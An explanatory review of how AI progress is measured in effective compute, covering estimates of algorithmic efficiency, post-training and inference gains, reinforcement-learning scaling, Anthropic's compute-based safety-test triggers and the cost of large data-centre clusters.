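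L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

The rates a and b describe how quickly models improve when their size and data stay the same. To convert them into growth in effective compute, we calculate how many more parameters would have the same effect as a year of progress. A year of progress multiplies the second term by e^(−a), as would making the model e^(a/α) times larger. Effective parameters therefore double every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and the same reasoning applies to data. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

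The team tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits E, which they could not estimate precisely from their data. It gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), or 0.43 OOM (0.25 to 0.80). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, attributed to a 2024 study, which matches this interval.

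The result is less certain than that interval suggests. When the team pooled the ten best versions of the equation, the median doubling time barely changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A doubling time of 1.5 months would mean a gain of 256x a year. Newer models also tended to be larger, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage came from better methods and how much from more compute.

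The equation also assumes that every developer at a given date has equally good methods, which is plainly false. Anson Ho, the study's first author, discussed this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He cited the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could make the estimated rate much too high or much too low, with the true rate perhaps as much as nine times slower. Ho called this potentially devastating. He also used updated data to give a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year, though the central figure remained about 3x.

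The study itself also warned that its data contained no efficiency gain of even 10,000 times, although its trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient. It offered no good evidence that the best modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

### Estimates from test scores

Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of whether a model can write software, and most tests of more useful skills quickly become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a longer record by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. The score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Because the tests overlap in the models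 they cover, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

To separate methods from compute, they wrote capability as:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k measures the benefit of more compute when the rest of training stays the same, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 units a year, which is equivalent to increasing compute by 0.77 OOM, or roughly 6x, each year.

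The estimates ranged from 1x to 50x (0 to 1.7 OOMs), mostly because k was estimated from so few models. Using k from Llama 2 gives 4x a year, while using k from Llama 3.1 gives 20x. A low k raises the estimate because compute then accounts for less of the observed improvement, leaving more to methods, and because each unit of improvement is then equivalent to more compute. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no firm reason to discard it. Using only the two older generations would give 4x to 5x.

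They also tracked the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, which gave 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x. The difference matters for forecasting because the most efficient model on the market may be much less capable than the best one.

Prices offer another way to estimate efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks how much it costs to run models that reach a given test score. It uses only open models, to limit the influence of changing competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. After these adjustments, it finds an improvement of about 3x a year, or 0.48 OOM. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the eight-month halving time and a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes that the three agree closely. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because prices reflect how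 efficiently a model runs, which can improve without any change in training efficiency.

### When the gain depends on the size of the run

The statistical estimates above treat a better method as worth the same factor in every training run. Suppose the method in the earlier example, worth 2x in a small run and 10x in a large one, is used in runs of 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The small run is then equivalent to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP under the old method, and the large run to 10²⁶. Applying 2x to both runs would understate the large run's effective compute fivefold, applying 10x to both would overstate the small run's fivefold, and applying a compromise of 4.5x would be off by more than a factor of two for each.

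Such a method also makes it look as if developers keep inventing new ones. A developer that moves from the small run to the large one raises its training compute by 4 OOMs but its effective compute by 4.7. If training compute grows 5x a year, the move takes almost six years. Anyone measuring against the old method over that period would record algorithmic progress of about 1.3x a year, even if nobody had a new idea after the period began.

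*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, used ablation experiments to test whether something like this had happened. These experiments change or remove one component of a model at a time and measure the effect. The researchers started with a small Transformer and varied components such as the normalisation (which keeps numbers inside the network in a manageable range) and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss, and most changes altered that amount by less than 2x.

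The gains also overlapped. When the team compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the dominant kind of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017, all the tested improvements together were worth 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes, they could account for less than 100x in small runs, while the historical trend implies 22,000x.

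They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply than the LSTM's as compute increased. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Removing the main improvements made since 2017 left the slope of the Transformer's curve almost unchanged, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

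The other gain that grew with scale came from a change in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. An influential 2020 scaling law led them to build models that were too large for the amount of training text. The 2022 law corrected the balance, which matters more for larger runs because following the older law wastes a larger share of their compute.

When the team extrapolated its results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for compute budgets in 2023, the switch to Transformers gave a 352x gain and the better balance gave 3.7x. All the changes together gave about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012 (0.32 OOM a year). Those two changes made up 88% of the progress, measured in OOMs.

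The 3,360x figure extrapolates far beyond the data, since the LSTM runs stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP. Anson Ho's discussion of the same project gives more than 20,000x at 10²³ FLOP, which shows how much the total depends on the fitted curves and the chosen scale. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have Transformers. The finding that the gain grows with scale is better supported than any particular total.

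The choice of baseline affects forecasts. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which the team took to be worth a constant 2x over dense ones, efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays flat when measured against dense Transformers. Aschenbrenner's count starts with GPT-4, which was already a Transformer. The count of physical compute therefore already includes the benefit that larger runs get from the Transformer's steeper curve, and adding it under algorithms would count it twice. A historical rate measured from 2012 is likely to overstate what a forecaster should add after GPT-4, unless researchers keep finding new methods whose advantage also grows with scale.

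### Rerunning history on small models

Two studies from 2026 avoid some of the statistical problems by training models or using records of controlled runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

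Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0x gain, and updating the recipe gave a 3.7x gain. Doing both gave about 15x, far less than the 44x that multiplying the two would suggest. The combined gain works out to 1.57x a year, or 0.20 OOM, with an interval of 1.49x to 1.65x. That interval is narrow, but it covers only one standard deviation and leaves out much of the uncertainty about whether each recipe was well tuned and representative of its year.

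Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used records from a public competition in which entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Entrants have to use the same text, so the records exclude gains from better data. He estimated progress of about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raised this to 2.2x a year, or 0.34 OOM. Some of the winning tricks probably work only at this size, as the competition's founder has acknowledged.

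These experiments are probably too small to show every gain at the frontier. Patel and Han's largest run used about a fifty-millionth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, so it could not show gains that appear only in large models. They also argue that many design changes were valuable mainly because they stopped very large runs from failing, not because they reduced the compute that small runs needed. Such changes let developers use more chips, so much of their benefit appears in the OOM count as physical compute.

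However, the gains from data could shrink in larger runs. Removing poor text helps a small model a lot because the model has little capacity. A large model can learn from more mixed text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it many times. Nobody has run the same experiment at frontier scale, so the net correction could be upward or downward.

### Followers improve faster than the frontier

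The highest estimates are of catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress, by contrast, is the gain in what the leading developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates only catch-up progress.

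Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an index that averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For each of several scores on the index, MIRI found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those compute figures gives the rate of progress at that score. The median across scores was 16x a year, or 1.21 OOMs. An average weighted by the author's judgement was 57x, or 1.76 OOMs, rounded to 60x in the title.

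The estimated rate ranged from 2.1x to about 30,000x a year, depending on the score. The highest rate was for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with what MIRI took to be far less compute, but training methods did not improve by a large factor in a week. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely thought inefficient, had produced the high figures. Without them the weighted average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, so these two models explain only a little of the result. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix and found about 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 400x, but they considered it unreliable.

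One comparison still makes rapid catch-up believable. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher on the tests, which implies that training efficiency improved at a rate of at least 40x a year. Part of its advantage came from writing out long chains of reasoning, which made it more expensive to run. But the two models also had similar scores before post-training, on a different set of tests, so reasoning cannot explain the whole reduction in training compute.

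Followers have an advantage over leaders because they can learn from a better model that already exists. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example from language processing, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and used 3% of the training compute. This is usually counted as a 33-fold gain, or 1.5 OOMs, because the small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the original.

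Gains from distillation do not carry over to the frontier. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, then distils it into one that is nearly as good using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company cannot spend another 10²⁶ FLOP on distillation and expect a model as good as one trained from scratch with 3 × 10²⁷, because it has no teacher that good to imitate. The small model shows how little compute others need to reproduce an ability, but multiplying frontier compute by the 33-fold saving would be a mistake. MIRI included distilled models on purpose, which makes sense for a study of how quickly abilities spread. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude them from their main estimate, though developers often do not disclose whether a model is distilled.

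Better data is harder to classify. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling all progress not explained by added compute "algorithmic" is misleading. Companies now filter web text heavily, pay for expert examples and generate synthetic text with existing models. If cleaner text makes the best model better at everything, it is a real gain in effective compute. If a larger model wrote the text, some of the compute saving is distillation. If developers choose text because it resembles the tests, scores rise faster than general ability.

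GPT-2 is a modest example of the last problem. Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched GPT-2's largest version on a test of everyday reasoning, using fewer than 30 billion tokens of carefully selected web text. The original training run used roughly 100 billion. Gundlach cautions that the selected text may simply have been closer to what that test required. He also thinks much of the reduction came from using fresh text instead of repeating the same text many times. He guesses that better text alone gave a gain of 2x to 4x over the whole period.

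Catch-up studies are especially exposed to these effects because they select the model that passes a test with the least training compute. A small model trained on data close to the test can set the trend even if it is weak elsewhere. So can a model whose training compute has been underestimated, and MIRI had to correct several such estimates before publishing. The MIRI study gives an overall guess of 20x a year for catch-up progress, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

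### The rate for a frontier forecast

The table puts the main estimates on the same scale, but their ranges are not directly comparable because some are statistical confidence intervals and others show the spread between methods or an author's judgement.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classification | 2.5x (1.4x to 8x) | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.90) |
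| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.80) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, by test scores | 6x (1x to 50x) | 0.78 (0 to 1.70) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Gains over LSTMs, extrapolated | 2.1x | 0.32 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3x | 0.48 |
| Gundlach | Small models, with better data | 2.2x | 0.34 |
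| Patel and Han | Small models, with better data | 1.57x (1.49x to 1.65x) | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.22) |
| MIRI | Catch-up | 16x to 57x | 1.21 to 1.76 |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10x (2x to 50x) | 1.00 (0.30 to 1.70) |

For pretraining at the frontier, 3x a year (about 0.5 OOM) is still the most defensible central figure, with a reasonable range of 2x to 6x (0.3 to 0.8 OOM). The controlled experiments suggest that the rate could be as low as 2x, since they found gains of 1.6x to 2.2x but could not detect gains that occur only in large runs. The 6x estimate from test scores belongs at the top of the range because it includes some benefits of post-training and depends heavily on the doubtful Llama 3.1 result. No single study has established the central figure, which is a judgement between these estimates. The 2024 estimate is close to it, but covers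 nothing after 2023 and partly measures the shift to Transformers, which cannot happen again.

Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year is higher mainly because it includes gains from post-training, and he presented it as a rough figure. He noted that 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 roughly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Better data and methods that help more at scale could explain some of that factor, but he was not convinced that they explained all of it. Adding a separate allowance for post-training to his figure would count the same gains twice.

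Algorithmic progress of 3x a year adds 1.9 OOMs over four years, and the range of 2x to 6x a year adds 1.2 to 3.1. Aschenbrenner's estimate is very close, at 1 to 3 OOMs with a best guess of 2, so the algorithmic part of his forecast holds up well, although the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for growth in physical compute. MIRI's central guess of 20x a year would give 5.2 OOMs from algorithms alone, more than Aschenbrenner's best guess for compute and algorithms combined. That rate is useful for estimating how soon a model trained with less compute might match today's best, but a forecast of the frontier should leave it out.

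## Whether post-training and inference compute fit on the same scale

The estimate of 3x a year for algorithms covers only pretraining. Developers also improve models after pretraining, with reinforcement learning, tools and longer answers. Aschenbrenner calls these gains "unhobbling" and left them out of his total. Other researchers have tried to convert them into multiples of training compute, and the results make sense for a given model on a given test. But they vary so much from test to test that few can be used in a general forecast.

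### Turning a better score into a multiple of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out the usual method in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The method records the score of a model trained with C FLOP after an improvement is applied, then estimates C′, the training compute that the same kind of model would need to reach that score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. They applied this method to published results for techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, or having it write many answers and choose one. Most techniques gave a gain of more than 5x, and any extra training typically used less than 1% of the original run's compute.

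One example is a verifier, a model that rates another model's answers to math problems. Training the verifier to check every step, not just the final answer, raised the share of problems solved by about 8 percentage points. On the same test, about 200 times more pretraining compute had raised that share by 20 points. If multiplying compute by the same factor always adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8x. If the extra pretraining had added only 10 points, the same gain would have counted as 69x. A high figure can therefore mean that the technique works well, or that extra pretraining raises scores on that test only slightly.

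Minerva, a Google model, shows how far the choice of test can move the result. Google took its PaLM language model and trained it further on carefully cleaned scientific text, using about 10% of the original compute. In some tests Minerva also used majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains:

| | MATH (competition problems) | OCWCourses (university science) | GSM8k (school word problems) | MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science) |
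|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | 1,700x | 67x | 5x | 5x |
| Extra training and majority voting | 1,200,000x | 2,400x | 6x | 12x |

The same extra training is worth 3.2 OOMs on one mathematics test and 0.7 on another. Davidson and colleagues found some of the high figures implausible and attributed them to the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A direct comparison still supports a gain of more than 67x on MATH, where the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which had 67 times as many parameters. But that PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, so the comparison understates the benefit of extra compute.

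Gains from several techniques probably don't multiply. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns when a developer applies several techniques to one task, but had too little data to measure them. The calculation is impossible for some tasks. A language model without access to other software cannot run a chemistry experiment however much pretraining it gets, so there is no C′ to estimate for the tools that make the experiment possible.

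Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method to the biggest post-training change since then. It fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's models, then used the curve to find how much compute would match the score of o1, the company's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reasoning training had the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by about 9. Similar estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ran from 1x to 100x, with a central figure of about 10x. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement.

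That 10x gain combines the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking when the model answers. For Claude, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain, in OOMs, to each, or about 3x apiece. Even this split overstates training's share, because with extended thinking switched off, the newer Claude still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. The comparison also assumes that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

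### The exchange between training and inference

If longer thinking can stand in for training, it should be possible to measure how much of one replaces the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes. Before each move, the program searched a tree of possible continuations, which Jones varied in size from 1 position to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times the inference compute with no loss of playing strength, so one OOM of training was worth about 1.2 OOMs of inference. This trade-off held only until the tree had shrunk to a single position.

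Jones had expected that improving play through inference would take much less compute than improving it through training, and was surprised that the exchange rate between the two was so close to one for one. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all positions.

The ratios for language models are similar but vary more. According to Davidson and colleagues, AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs and submits a few, gained at least as much from 1,000 times more candidates as from 100 times more training compute. That is 3 OOMs of inference for at least 2 of training. Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed several such techniques in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) and estimated that 1 to 2 OOMs of inference could save about 1 OOM of training. But they warned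 that techniques and subjects differ too much for a precise general rate.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two models closer to current ones. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, one model needed 1.6 million tokens, while a model with ten times its training compute needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 OOMs, which is almost exactly the Hex rate.

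Under the usual scaling laws, however, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many parameters, so it uses about three times as much compute per token. On that assumption, the smaller model used only 4.5 times as much inference compute as the larger one, a difference of 0.7 OOM. The rate for reasoning models is therefore probably of the same order as the one Jones found, but a single comparison at one score isn't enough for a more precise estimate.

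Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, so no exchange rate between training and inference compute applies to those tasks. Even where a rate does apply, a developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, another reached that score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost.

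### What more reinforcement learning buys

Pretraining has scaling laws that hold over many orders of magnitude. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent for reinforcement learning, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems with answers that a computer could check. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the share of correct attempts, R, with an S-shaped curve:

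R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe in one comparison, a model at the halfway point reaches 90% of the possible gain with three times the compute and 99% with ten times, so another OOM can add at most the remaining 1%.

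The forecasts worked well. In the longest run, of 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. The ceiling for the best recipe was 0.61, and three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of 0.02. In an earlier version of the recipe, doing one sensitive part of the calculation at higher numerical precision had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

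The ceiling therefore depends on the model, recipe and set of problems, and a developer can raise it by changing any of them. Because the value of more reinforcement learning depends partly on the pretrained model, a forecast cannot treat pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate terms that each keep adding OOMs. The study also used far less compute than frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimated 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4, although on slower chips than the study used.

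*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the ceiling may matter little in practice, because the levelling off usually comes far beyond the amount of compute that most developers can afford. The paper compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and both fitted the data almost perfectly. Its extrapolations were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. Twice the compute is 0.3 OOM, so neither curve helps much with a forecast several OOMs ahead.

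The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that the returns to scaling reinforcement learning are poor. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose from 20% to 80% over about two OOMs of inference, but only from about 33% to 66% over two OOMs of reinforcement learning. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs about twice as many OOMs for the same improvement, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much of it. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, roughly agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over four OOMs.

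To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord equated one step between GPT generations, about 100 times more pretraining compute, with 1,000 times more inference. Doubling the OOMs, as before, to convert inference into reinforcement learning gives 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning for one such step. He cited Jones for the conversion from pretraining to inference, but Jones's rate is 15 times more inference for 10 times more pretraining. At that rate, 100 times more pretraining equals 225 times more inference, which lowers the final figure to about 50,000. The conclusion that reinforcement learning scales worse than pretraining still holds, but the figure is too sensitive to the conversion rate to use in a forecast.

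Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence was limited. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord was estimating slopes from a few points. Better methods also make performance improve faster with compute. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If frontier developers have found a similar improvement, an OOM of reinforcement learning would now improve performance about as much as an OOM of inference, and a gain equivalent to a GPT step would take 225x to 1,000x the compute. Epoch AI still agreed with Ord that more inference often seems the better use of compute on tasks a model can already do with enough thinking.

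### Cheap only while it is small

Poor returns on reinforcement learning compute did not matter much at first, because the first reasoning models were trained with so little of it. The table holds pretraining compute at 1 unit and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold at each step.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the last step |
|---|---|---|
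| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x (0.04 OOM) |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x (0.26 OOM) |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x (0.74 OOM) |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x (0.96 OOM) |

The first two steps multiply reinforcement learning compute by 100 but less than double total training compute, while the next two multiply reinforcement learning compute by 100 again and make the total 50 times larger. Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling their total training compute. They can't repeat that increase without making the total many times larger.

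Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had made a similar forecast a few months earlier. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times the reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI expected that pace to last perhaps a year, after which reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about 4x a year at the time.

It is hard to say exactly when each company's reinforcement learning compute caught up with its pretraining compute, because estimates of the starting share differ so much. Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from China, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated about 20% for the closely related DeepSeek-R1. With growth of 10x every four months, the lower share would reach parity with pretraining in under six months and the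 higher one in under three. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 was at parity by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, so most of the cheap growth was probably over by 2026.

### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Anthropic faced these measurement problems when it decided how often to test its models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, sets out the tests and the safeguards that depend on them. A model can become more dangerous after a test if someone finds a better way to use it. Davidson and colleagues describe the safety buffer that Anthropic used in 2023 to allow for this. A model passed a dangerous task even if it succeeded only 10% of the time, and passing half of the tasks was enough to cross the threshold.

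Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says a comprehensive assessment was required if effective compute had increased more than fourfold or six months had passed since the last one. Because time alone could trigger a new assessment, Anthropic did not need to convert every post-training improvement into effective compute.

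A fourfold increase in effective compute is 0.6 OOM. If training compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year and pretraining efficiency by 0.5, effective compute would grow that much in six months, so both triggers would be reached at about the same time. The six-month trigger matters most when a company improves its models without larger training runs, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.

The post criticised Anthropic for promising only to check the triggers "routinely", and favoured a firm commitment to full tests at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy disputed this, but conceded that past tests had fallen well short of drawing out the models' full capabilities. The employee argued that this did not matter because the models were so far below the danger thresholds. A measure of training compute does not capture such a shortfall, which depends on how skilfully the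 testers use the model.

Anthropic kept the two-stage assessment in versions 2.1 and 2.2, both from 2025. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite, according to the version history on Longterm Wiki. The policy now relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes with some redactions and aims to submit to independent reviewers. A report can cover tools, post-training and the quality of the tests without reducing them to a multiple of compute.

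### What belongs in the total

The FLOP used for reinforcement learning are physical computation, so they belong in training compute, as long as the forecaster states which stages the figure includes. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, including it adds 0.3 OOM. Better post-training methods are harder to include. The introduction of reasoning training was worth roughly 1 OOM of effective compute on suitable tests, but it was a one-time gain, so we can infer little from it about yearly gains.

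Adding all the gains together counts some of them twice. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 20 times GPT-4's compute and uses the same amount again for reinforcement learning, for a total of 40 times, or 1.6 OOMs. If pretraining methods are ten times more efficient than GPT-4's, effective compute is up by 2.3 OOMs counting pretraining alone, or 2.6 counting both. Even 2.6 is generous, because nobody has shown that the gain in pretraining efficiency also applies to reinforcement learning.

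The defensible figure for training is 2.3 to 2.6 OOMs. Adding 1 OOM for reasoning training and about 1 more for inference, because the model writes answers 30 times as long, would bring the total to 4.6 OOMs but count some contributions twice. The estimate for reasoning training already includes the benefit of longer answers, and the 40x already includes the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning gain. A forecaster should report the longer answers alongside the training figure, with the test scores they produce and the cost of each answer. Tools and software that let a model plan and check its work should also be reported alongside it, since their value depends so heavily on the task.

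## What a cluster costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars buys

Physical compute is the part of effective compute that money buys most directly. A developer that spends ten times as much on the same type of chip gets one more OOM, provided it runs the chips for as long and keeps them as busy. How many OOMs a given sum buys depends on the price of each chip (including its share of the building's cost), the length of the training run, and how much of the cluster the run uses. The "cost" of a model can also mean several things.

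### Three ways to price a training run

People often say that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, while *Situational Awareness* estimates that the cluster used to train it cost about $500 million. Both can be right, because the lower figure is roughly the cost of renting the chips for the training run. Running about 25,000 A100s for 95 days takes 57 million chip-hours, which would cost $57 million to $114 million at $1 to $2 per chip-hour.

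The higher figure is the full cost of the cluster, which Aschenbrenner estimated in two ways. Renting the 25,000 A100s for two to three years at $1 an hour each would cost $440 million to $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s, which he treated as equivalent, would cost $250 million at $25,000 each. He assumed that chips make up half the cost of a cluster, so the total would be $500 million.

Aschenbrenner called it a mistake to quote a training run's cost as the rent for its cluster. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for only three months, and the developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. He is right about how much someone must invest before the run can start. But the developer can keep using the cluster after the run ends, so charging its whole price to one model overstates that model's cost.

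A training run's amortised cost is the equipment's purchase price multiplied by the fraction of its working life that the run used. GPT-4's 95-day run used 9% to 13% of a working life of two to three years, so its share of the $500 million purchase price was about $43 million to $65 million.

Rental costs also change as chips improve. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into rent by multiplying the chip-hours a run needs by an hourly price of $1.50 to $3. On H100s at 40% utilisation, repeating GPT-4's training run would take about 15 million chip-hours, which would cost $30 million at $2 an hour. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price give a rent of $130 million to $1.2 billion.

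The three prices are even further apart for a large modern site. Epoch AI modelled a US data centre with 1 gigawatt (GW) of servers, all Nvidia GB200 systems, which use the Blackwell chips that followed the H100. Owning and running it costs $8.5 billion a year. To get the yearly cost of capital, the model multiplies the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and the price of the buildings by 0.13. These factors cover wear and the return that investors expect. The yearly cost of the site rises to about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for only three years, and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

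At $8.5 billion a year, a 100-day run using the whole site would have an amortised cost of $2.3 billion. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated that a Blackwell site a tenth of this size earns nearly $200 million a month, which implies that renting the whole site for the same run would cost about $6.5 billion. Building the site would cost around $40 billion.

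### What a gigawatt costs

Companies usually describe data centres by their electrical power, so many cost estimates are per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this. The other $14 billion pays for electrical and cooling equipment, the building, construction labour and land.

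A whole facility draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. A site with 1 GW of total power has only about 0.77 GW of servers, and Epoch AI puts the site's cost closer to $30 billion. Two estimates can differ by a third because one counts only server power and the other counts the whole facility's power.

The yearly model described above implies a slightly lower price. Applying its factors of 0.24 and 0.13 to $30 billion of hardware and $14 billion of other costs gives $9 billion a year before electricity. The model's total is only $8.5 billion with electricity, so it must be based on cheaper equipment or buildings. If the split between hardware and other costs is the same, the capital cost would be just under $40 billion per gigawatt of servers.

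Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Graphics processors account for 39% of that, or almost $14 billion, and mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third. Generators and turbines make up about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, cooling 4%, and storage just over 1%. Backup supplies that keep servers running through brief power failures make up another 4%.

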